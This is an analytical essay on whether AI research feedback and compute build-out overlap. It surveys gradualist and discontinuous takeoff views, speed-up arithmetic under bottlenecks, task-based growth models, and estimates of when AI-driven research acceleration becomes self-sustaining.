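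One participant offered an explanation on Yudkowsky's behalf, comparing AI research to a steam locomotive. People can push a locomotive with no pistons at perhaps 1 kilometre an hour. Once the pistons are fitted, it accelerates to 100 without settling at a steady 20 on the way. In AI research, the missing piston would be some essential ability, perhaps judging which experiments are worth running. But people can supply the missing ability for AI, which they can't do for a locomotive. For this reason, Christiano expected people and AI together to outpace AI alone for some time, which would prolong the handover.

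### Automated research as one industry among many

In 2022 Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, defended the attention they and Yudkowsky had given the subject. The conclusion they cared about was that sufficiently capable AI would rapidly leave people far behind, whether or not anyone ever built a seed AI. Christiano replied in the comments that this missed his disagreement, which was about what happens first.

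He began by observing that improving AI is one of many things people do, and that there is no obvious reason for AI to surpass people at it long before the others. He guessed, using a range he admitted to making up, that AI would be better than people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it was better at AI research. Within AI research, machines would also take over some parts of a project while people still added value in others. He expected acceleration to take years rather than decades, in a world where AI was already a large industry and companies learned from one another's improvements much as they do now.

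Christiano contrasted this with the picture he attributed to Yudkowsky's circle, in which AI's early gains stall until a single innovation lifts Yudkowsky's k above 1, and AI then pulls away from a world that still looks ordinary. Older writing from that circle argued that people evolved machinery for seeing but not for programming, so an AI with something like a sense for code might far outdo them. Christiano pointed out that the coding models of 2022 had learned to program in much the same styles and with the same tools as people, and that their coding ability was improving roughly in step with their other abilities. This was a fair objection, although later models could still diverge from human methods.

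He also made a testable prediction that by the time AI is doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems should be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year outside AI research. His middle estimate was about a trillion. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the company may have reached that doubling in 2026.

The reply he received partly conceded the argument, saying that earlier writing had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. Others in the discussion still expected thresholds of some kind. Starting a new scientific field, for example, is a bigger step than improving an existing one, and the human brain can do astrophysics and biochemistry without having evolved separately for either. If AI gains that general capacity suddenly, many fields could open to it at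 once, which would be a reason to expect a jump in what AI discovers. But AI companies would still have to explain why none of their weaker models had helped.

### Hanson and the spread of small innovations

Robin Hanson defended an older version of gradualism in the 2008 debate. As Alexander recounts it, Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. Many people invent and improve many technologies over decades, and each gives the others something to build on, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways. Industrialisation changed the world enormously without happening at any one moment.

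Hanson did not deny that machines would improve machines, and he expected growth to speed up. In a growth model he published in 2001, machines first take the jobs where their advantage is greatest and later most of the rest, and growth rises rapidly from 4.3 percent a year to a much higher rate. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about where the improvement would happen. Yudkowsky thought a fairly simple algorithm could outdo the human brain, so one project might have everything it needed. Hanson thought the useful pieces would be scattered among many firms, and that no project could get far ahead of the economy that supplied it.

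The record is mixed for both of them. Hanson expected copies of human brains to come before other advanced AI, but machine learning has advanced much further than brain copying. Development of the leading models is also more concentrated than he had in mind, with only a few companies building them. But those models depend on chips, data, software and published methods from many other organisations, as he would have predicted. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes current self-improvement in terms close to his, as specialised tools that automate routine parts of research while researchers link them into larger workflows.

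Concentration and timing are separate matters, though participants in the 2008 debate tended to treat them together. A single company could hold most of the world's AI research, and feedback could still build up over years, with people doing less of the work each year.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The writer Magnus Vinding traces much of the dispute to the word "intelligence", which can mean either an individual's cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests are meant to measure, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Landing on the moon takes intelligence in the second sense, and no individual has enough in the first sense to do it without rockets, factories and many other people. Jebari and Lundborg made a similar distinction between intelligence and techne.

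Vinding builds two models on this difference. In Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main source of technological progress and the main limit on it. Once machines exceed people in enough cognitive abilities, that limit disappears, and the economy may double in months or weeks. Vinding places Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom close to this model. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among several, alongside energy, manufacturing and specialised instruments. Recursive improvement in this model is centuries old, because people in 1500 were already using their best tools to make better ones. Machines that surpass people at every cognitive task remove only one of the bottlenecks, so growth continues roughly on trend.

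Vinding favours Model 2 partly because progress has come from tools and knowledge while individual ability has changed little, a point Jebari and Lundborg also made. Some people who lived more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. He adds that removing every combustion engine or telephone from the world of 1950 would have made growth negative, so tools as well as people were contributing to growth.

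The point about brains counts strongly against any simple link between brainpower and growth. The point about engines is weaker. Removing something essential always does damage, but that doesn't tell us whether more of it would have sped things up. For example, a bakery can't make bread without ovens, but extra ovens won't help if it has too few bakers.

Model 2 also fits some industries better than others. Developing a new aircraft takes wind tunnels, factories and years of flight tests, whereas AI research needs mainly computers and people who know what to run on them. Automating the cognitive work therefore removes a larger share of the constraints on AI research. Vinding's forecast of steady growth might hold for the whole economy while AI progress accelerated.

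Model 2 shows that one can believe the phases overlap without expecting acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a related position on AI research, arguing that models become central to building their successors, but that friction reduces each gain and progress looks closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

### Smooth curves with sudden effects

Continuous improvement on one measure can produce abrupt change on another. The early GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a language model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied, in the comments that Alexander collected, that you can't tell from the scores alone that a model scoring 0.80 will be useful while one scoring 0.90 is nearly useless. Yudkowsky asked what it could mean to be a gradualist about practical abilities when nobody knows how they relate to the smooth trend in scores.

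Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast practical measures too, such as spending on AI or the jobs it does, and expected them to change gradually as well. He said Yudkowsky should name a better measure if he had one. Christiano thought the apparent leaps in ability were mostly artefacts of measurement. If a test counts only finished projects, scores can jump even when reliability at each step rises gradually. This is a good reply about tests, but it helps less where real work is also valuable only once the whole project is finished.

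Computer Go is the awkward case for him. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, or 16 years' worth of progress in about five. After some adjustments, he put it roughly ten years ahead of trend. He attributed the jump to neglect, arguing that few people had worked seriously on Go, so a well-funded team could make a decade of gains at once. AI research in 2026 is not neglected, so by this reasoning it should advance more evenly. The explanation is plausible, but automating research is a fairly narrow task, and progress on narrow tasks can come in bursts even when the average over thousands of tasks is smooth.

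The change could also show up late in economic output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI output that grows steadily from a tiny base and has no major effect on total output until shortly before it dominates. A reply to that piece tests this with arithmetic, assuming that AI output adds to a constant human output. The table extends the calculation to several growth rates.

| Yearly multiplication of AI output | AI's share of all output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy over the previous four years |
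|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 67% | 185% |
| 3 times | 50% | 98% |
| 4 times | 33% | 50% |
| 10 times | 11% | 12% |

Christiano's forecast requires at least 100 percent in the last column. It holds if AI output triples each year or grows more slowly, since a little ordinary growth in human output brings the second row up to 100 percent. It fails badly if AI output grows tenfold each year, even though that growth is exponential throughout. Whether his forecast about the world economy comes true therefore depends on how fast AI output grows, not just on whether it grows continuously.

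Smooth growth can still be fast. Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff, which multiplies its workforce by 100,000 and could lead to vastly superhuman systems in under a year. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that less than a year would separate AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them. Christiano's own sequence is just as fast if each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After the takeover, the doublings would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the infinite series would add up to one year.

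That series could not run to its end, because the length of a round would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that each round of feedback takes some time, since somebody or something has to build and test the new system before it can help build the next one.

Defenders of overlap can accept nearly all of this, because they claim that AI research accelerates measurably before full automation, not that the transition will be slow.

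### What would count against overlap

Smooth progress so far is weak evidence for either side. As Alexander put it, Christiano expects everything to grow at a nice steady rate, and Yudkowsky expects the same until we suddenly die. Their predictions differ on how partial automation affects the pace of research.

The strongest evidence against early feedback would be several years in which AI did a growing share of research but progress was no faster than chips and staff alone would explain. METR's estimate for Anthropic points the other way, but a later analysis might credit more of the speed-up to extra computing power. An experiment would be more convincing than such estimates. A company could withhold AI from a random half of its research teams for several months, and if those teams got as much done as the rest, the case for early feedback would be seriously weakened.

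A sudden jump in the pace of research at the end would also count against overlap. Suppose AI had taken over nine tenths of research tasks but raised the pace by only a few percent, and the pace then rose twentyfold within months of AI taking over the rest. That would match the two-phase picture almost exactly and contradict Christiano's claim about matching pace. If the pace had already doubled or tripled while people were still doing some of the research, that would fit overlap much better, however fast it rose afterwards.

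Christiano's 2022 reply would be wrong about the order of events if AI doubled the pace of its own research while earning little in other industries. That result would not count against the general model, because feedback would still have started early.

The overlap model also holds that outside inputs, such as chips, still matter after AI does most of the research. If laboratories with few chips then kept up with laboratories that had a hundred times as many, the build-out would no longer matter, and the sequence model would be right about the later stage even if feedback had begun early.

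## How much partial automation speeds up research

If AI can do half of the work in AI research, then under the overlap model research should already be a good deal faster. Defenders of the build-out-first model can reply that people still do the other half at their old pace, so research hardly speeds up until AI does nearly everything. Who is right depends on how the parts of research fit together, and simple arithmetic can provide much of the answer.

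### Adding up the time

Imagine a project made up of 100 days of tasks, each of which has to wait for the one before. If AI does half of them ten times as fast as people, its 50 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 55 days, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does a share s of the work at k times human speed,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Under Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 argument about adding processors to a computer, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents, where the limit comes from the parts of a job that need fresh human judgement. If AI does a share s of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − s) however fast AI becomes, so the limit is 2 when AI does half the work.

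The formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every task. In practice, researchers can often do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. A researcher who would once have chosen carefully which of ten designs to test might have AI build all ten. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula for inputs that can partly replace each other, and here it gives a speed-up of k^s.

| Share of research AI does | Task times add, AI 10 times as fast | Task times add, AI unlimited in speed | Cobb-Douglas, AI 10 times as fast |
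|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit | 10 |

Even when task times add, automating half of research nearly doubles its pace, provided AI is much faster than people at that half. The speed-up is 1.8 times if AI is ten times as fast as people, and it can't exceed 2 times however fast AI gets, because people still do the other half.

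The share s is the fraction of project time that the tasks took before AI arrived, and it is easy to overestimate. If coding took 30 percent of a project and AI now writes 90 percent of the code, AI does 27 percent of the original work, and the speed-up is at most 1.37. Checking AI's output also takes time, and ten days of it in the 100-day project would cut the speed-up from 1.8 to about 1.5.

By the same arithmetic, the 26 percent of research that AI completed at Anthropic would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times, near the bottom of METR's range for the company. A larger speed-up would mean that AI also speeds up work that people lead, or that plentiful AI work partly replaces scarce human work, and both seem likely.

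### A steady process that looks like a break

Suppose that AI is 100 times as fast as people at the tasks it can do, and that it takes over another tenth of research every year. If the total time research takes is the sum of its task times, the pace is about twice the original after five years, just under five times after eight, about nine times after nine, and 100 times after ten. Automating the last tenth of the tasks therefore multiplies the pace by about eleven, which is more than automating the first nine tenths did.

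With strict bottlenecks, the pace of research rises modestly for years and then jumps, even though AI takes over the same amount of work each year. Someone watching only the pace might conclude that AI had crossed a threshold of capability, and so mistake an overlap for a sequence. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the pace rises by the same 58 percent every year, so there is no jump.

This gives defenders of the build-out-first model a good reason to expect a late surge without assuming an undiscovered insight or a sudden jump in intelligence. The earlier years still matter, because a forecaster who missed a doubling by year five would already be badly wrong. The surge also depends on AI automating all of research. If the last tenth can't be automated, the pace levels off at about ten times the original.

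### Task-based models

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model partial automation across a whole economy, treating AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the Industrial Revolution. They divide production into many tasks. Capital (machines and computers) does the automated tasks, and people do the rest. They then apply the same division to research.

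The most important number in such a model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, a process needs its inputs in fixed proportions. At one, it follows the Cobb-Douglas formula. Above one, enough of one input can make up for having none of the other. Aghion and colleagues mostly assume a value below one, which they call a "weak link" case because the scarcest input limits total output. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in 1967. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their share of the economy shrank, while the share of services, which improved slowly, grew.

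Their results depend on whether automation happens once or keeps going:

- If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, research output rises, but in the long run ideas accumulate no faster than before. (This assumes that new ideas get harder to find.)
- If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth is permanently faster. A fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At 10 percent a year, the number of researchers per remaining task rises by 11 percent a year, as though the company kept hiring.
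- If AI takes over every research task, growth can accelerate without limit, unless new ideas become too hard to find.
- In the Cobb-Douglas case, growth can accelerate without limit even if AI never does everything. In one of their examples, automating half of production and half of research is enough, provided new ideas raise output strongly enough.

The second result matters for the overlap model because a human bottleneck slows research less if it keeps shrinking. GovAI similarly concludes from later work that an intelligence explosion is possible in principle if AI takes over tasks fast enough, even while some tasks remain hard to automate.

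Aghion and colleagues also point out that the fastest computer of 2016 did more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as one of the fastest of the Second World War, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Arithmetic became almost free, but other inputs limited growth. The comparison is loose because AI research uses arithmetic far more intensively than the economy does, but it shows that a huge improvement in one input can have a small overall effect.

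Some economists apply this reasoning to AI research itself. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson described an extreme version of their view, that no amount of AI labour could make AI progress more than two or three times as fast. If total research time is the sum of the times spent on each task, this limit implies that between a third and a half of current research time would remain however capable AI became. That is more plausible if the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments to finish than if it is spent thinking and coding.

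Forecasters take the possibility of such limits seriously. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, they gave only an 18 percent chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, even assuming that it could outdo human researchers on month-long projects.

### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson (2023) built a task-based model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, and that there would be enough computing power to run all the AI workers.

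His best guess is that training AI that can do everything takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of everything, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. One reason is that OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size, a factor of 90,000, might be enough. He also uses the weak relation between brain size and IQ in people, which, "extrapolating heroically", suggests a factor of only about 100. Neither argument is strong, and no one has yet measured the gap.

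Davidson then simulates how quickly effective compute would grow as companies spend more on training, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, while AI takes over a growing share of the work in all three. When AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so research at least doubles. Abundant AI work can also partly make up for scarce human work, which in his best guess raises research by up to another factor of four. Automating a share s of the tasks multiplies research by between 1/(1 − s) and 1/(1 − s)³. For three quarters of the tasks, the range is 4 to about 60.

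These boosts compound, because faster research lets AI take on new tasks sooner. Suppose that people alone would add 10 percentage points a year to s, the share of tasks AI can do, so that going from 20 to 100 percent takes eight years. If AI's help multiplies the pace by only 1/(1 − s), the lower end of Davidson's range, the same increase takes 3.2 years. Going from 20 to 60 percent takes 2.4 of those years, and going from 60 to 100 takes 0.8. Early feedback can therefore shorten the transition by a factor of 2.5 even with strict bottlenecks, though this calculation ignores new ideas becoming harder to find.

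Davidson's full simulations gave about the same factor.

| Davidson's estimate | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation without help from AI | 8 |
| Full model without help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with help from AI, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

The middle 80 percent of the simulation results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median was 4.3 years, because AI might pass the 20 percent mark in research well before passing it in the wider economy.

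Build-out and feedback overlap throughout this model. AI would take far longer to reach the harder tasks without the growth in spending and chips, and the transition would take more than twice as long without the feedback. Astral Codex Ten, which described the model for general readers, found it easy to move the date of human-level AI by changing the inputs, but harder to find settings that eliminated the acceleration. Two settings that did were very strong bottlenecks and a heavy penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.

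### What has changed since 2023

Several of Davidson's inputs now look too slow. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency for training advanced AI doubled every two and a half years, which he called conservative. Cunningham and colleagues collect later estimates that it grows 3 to 10 times a year, which imply a doubling every three and a half to eight months. Davidson also expected investment to rise sharply at a "wake-up" point, which his model placed around 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already called that date far too late.

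In his rough calculation, effective compute for the biggest training run grew about fivefold a year at first and later about two and a half times. At the more recent rate of about twelvefold a year, it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years without any further boost from AI. Faster build-out thus shortens the transition by itself and leaves less time to distinguish its effects from those of feedback. However, the recent rates may not last, since power and money could both run short.

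The strength of the bottlenecks remains uncertain. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.67, and later models of AI-driven growth use values from 0.5 to about 0.67. Most of the evidence for these values comes from how capital and labour replace each other in the wider economy, and there is no particular reason to expect AI research to behave the same way.

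His model also leaves out data and assumes that companies put each new AI to work immediately. He thought such frictions would lengthen the transition by roughly 30 percent, but he also added about 10 percentage points to his estimate of the chance that it would take less than a year, mainly because capabilities might jump.

### More tasks or more workers

Growth models often measure research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

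Tadepalli separates two ways in which better AI speeds up research, which he calls capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power, so raising it is like hiring more AI workers of the same kind. Doing an already automated task better also counts as a gain in efficiency, because he treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones.

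Faster research needs both more AI workers and AI that can do more tasks. If AI workers multiply but can do only half of the tasks, the tasks left to humans limit total output. A company whose AI learns to do more tasks without growing in number has to divide the same AI labour among more tasks. The table uses Tadepalli's formula with his central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution. Research output is set to 1 for a company with no AI, and the first column compares the total labour that AI can supply with that of the human staff.

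| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the human staff | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times the human staff | 5.5 | 68 | 100 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, eleven times as much AI labour raises output by only 30 percent. With nine AI workers for every person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent does not increase output, because all the labour is already in use. A company that increases both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do raises its output from 4.2 to 100.

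Even an accurate count of automated tasks is therefore not enough to forecast the pace of research. Making AI cheaper to run is also not the same as widening the range of what it can do.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast capability grows. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He uses the times people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how work is spread across task lengths. His central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the work still left to people. If people start with half the work, they have 20 percent after one doubling and 8 percent after two. He attributes less than half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

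The weak point is the assumption that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. Choosing which of two experiments to run may take a person ten minutes, but AI could still be bad at it after mastering week-long programming tasks. If research contains many short tasks of this kind, the share of work left to humans will shrink more slowly than one would expect from the time horizon.

For efficiency, Tadepalli relies mainly on how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test has fallen, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That rate is about 3.2 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8, and he combines it with slower estimates from training. He concludes that a doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of 2.5. Because a smaller human share relaxes the bottleneck so strongly,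 efficiency is the more likely of the two to hold research back, and it did so in 80 percent of his simulations. (Both were fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent.)

This conflicts with the common view that a few hard-to-automate tasks are the main obstacle. But Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power needed to run AI workers, not the computing power needed for their experiments. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, although such AI might find research directions that no number of ordinary researchers would.

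### Can labour replace experiments?

In his 2023 talk, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to a rapid speed-up, because a company might have millions of AI researchers and still have to wait weeks for each result. He suggested that these researchers could get more from the same chips by finding subtle bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and analysing the results more carefully. They could also work on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools, which in a particular area can help as much as using 5 or even 20 times more training compute. These suggestions are sensible, but most save only a fraction of the computing power, and it's unclear how much they would help if AI labour grew a thousandfold.

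Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and experimental compute can replace each other. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes the company's headcount, average pay, research compute and the price of renting chips.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. Over this period, computing became much cheaper compared with researchers. If a company can easily substitute computing for researchers, it should buy far more computing power per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should barely change.

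Whitfill and Wu ran this test in two ways. When they measured experimental input as raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with 2.58 percent more research compute per employee. Labour and compute therefore looked like good substitutes. On this estimate, abundant AI labour could keep research accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, as long as new ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

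They then measured experimental input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A company whose research compute and largest training run both grow tenfold can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

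The results differ because the two inputs had opposite price trends. Raw computing got cheaper and companies shifted spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew so quickly that a single near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace those experiments.

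Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the estimate of −0.10. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for 2024, in which OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not harm the results if the true ratio was constant, but it could invalidate both if the true ratio changed as the companies grew.

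The estimate of 2.58 also varies with the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, where compute eventually limits progress. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the answer, but it changes the answer completely. However, the data behind the raw measure are better.

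More years of the same data might not settle how labour and compute relate in AI research, because pay, chip prices and training runs all changed together. That relation could also change as AI improves. If AI became better than people at predicting from small experiments how a method would perform at full size, a company could learn more from the same chips.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and propose experiments inside AI companies. A company could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. It could save money by varying AI labour instead of human staff. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If they expected nearly as much progress from doubling researchers alone as from doubling both, that would be a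 reason to doubt that chips are already the main limit, though it would be little evidence of what a thousandfold increase in AI labour would do.

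## When feedback becomes strong enough to sustain acceleration

A company whose AI doubles the pace of research may get only that one doubling. To keep accelerating, it needs the faster research to produce AI that speeds research up again, by enough to offset the greater difficulty of the remaining discoveries. If each round does this, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of chips and staff. Otherwise, progress slows down once those inputs stop growing, however useful the AI is.

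Feedback can sustain acceleration once it passes a threshold, but nothing changes abruptly when AI crosses it. The overlap model can therefore be right that feedback builds up gradually from an early stage, and the build-out-first model can also be right that progress depends on growing outside inputs only until AI reaches the threshold.

### A threshold in a smooth process

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, the equation is

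growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, for example, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate from the same effort. With a fixed research staff, efficiency would keep growing, but at a falling rate.

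Cunningham and colleagues then add a feedback loop in which higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises research effort by s percent. The growth rate then rises by λs percent because of the added effort and falls by β percent because ideas have become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λs exceeds β.

The paper states the same condition as a total elasticity greater than one. This elasticity, 1 − β + λs, is the percentage by which the yearly gain in efficiency rises when efficiency is 1 percent higher. If the gain rises by less than 1 percent, it becomes a smaller fraction of efficiency, and growth slows. The table assumes that efficiency is initially tripling every year and that outside inputs stay fixed from then on.

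| Total elasticity | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Growth rate by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 68 | 0.06 times |
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 18 | 0.5 times |
| 1 | 4.2 | 12.6 | The same |
| 1.05 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 16 times |

With noisy data, an elasticity of 0.95 is hard to tell from one of 1.05 for the first few years. But by the time efficiency has risen a millionfold, the growth rate has halved at 0.95 and doubled at 1.05.

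Feedback speeds up growth even below the threshold. If the strength of the loop is defined as λs/β, the threshold is a strength of 1. When outside research effort grows steadily, the equation implies that efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as it would without the loop, so a loop at half the threshold strength doubles the long-run growth rate. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic can therefore be compatible with feedback that isn't self-sustaining. In that case, the doubled pace would last only as long as the company kept adding researchers and chips.

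### The calibration

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues split it into three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency.

The return to research, λ/β, is the long-run percentage growth in efficiency for each percent of growth in research effort. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In the calibration, efficiency triples every year, and staff and chips each grow about threefold, so the return is about 1.

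The calibration measures capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each extra ECI point multiplies capability by about 2.7. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent, or 0.065 of an ECI point. Using another scale would change this factor and the middle one in opposite directions, leaving the product the same.

With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, the loop reaches the threshold if each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Gaining one ECI point requires efficiency to improve by roughly that much, which makes further ideas harder to find, so research effort has to rise by about the same amount to keep the growth rate constant. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

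Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with recent experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff at Anthropic have reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift over those 16 points.

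The 9 percent is probably too high. It relies on the staff's own estimate of a fourfold uplift, from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent a point. Research also needs chips, so total research effort rises by less than people's productivity does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people have a one-third weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula for research effort, a fourfold uplift raises the total by only 59 percent, or about 3 percent a point.

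Spending provides another check, but a rough one, because the estimates behind it date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks. They imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. The effect on total research depends on how much of the research budget goes to running those workers. Even at 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half its budget on them to reach the threshold, and at 15 percent the whole budget would fall just short. No AI company publishes this share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small.

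However, an average over 16 points may hide a steep rise. If the gain had climbed evenly from 2 percent for the first point to 16 percent for the last, the average would still be 9 percent, but the newest model would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and that the gains reported in surveys are growing. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

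Uncertainty about the return to research could by itself reverse the conclusion. Estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from about 2.5 times for pretraining large models to 10 times for the whole training process. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year now that companies run many AI coding agents.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
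|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.4 | 11% |

A gain of 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration in the third row, while a gain of 3 percent would fall short in every row. Based on the calibration, the loop was more likely than not below the threshold in mid-2026, but the calibration is too rough to show how far below.

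### Returns to software research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses longer records to estimate the return to research, fitting Jones's equation to several fields. Its most detailed software case is Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have recorded its strength and their testing since 2013. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests run per day and estimates a return of 0.83.

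Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by only 23 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second, as in the calibration above, would have given a return of 2.4. This shortcut works only when growth has settled into a steady pattern, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. If the shortcut were equally misleading for language models, the true return would be about a third, and each ECI point would have to add about 46 percent to research effort. But the shortcut came close to the full method for the productivity of the whole US economy, where Erdil and colleagues got 0.27 from the shortcut and 0.25 from the full method.

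Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, brings these estimates together with others.

| Field | Central estimate of the return | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming that research effort helps at all |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Few data |
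| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
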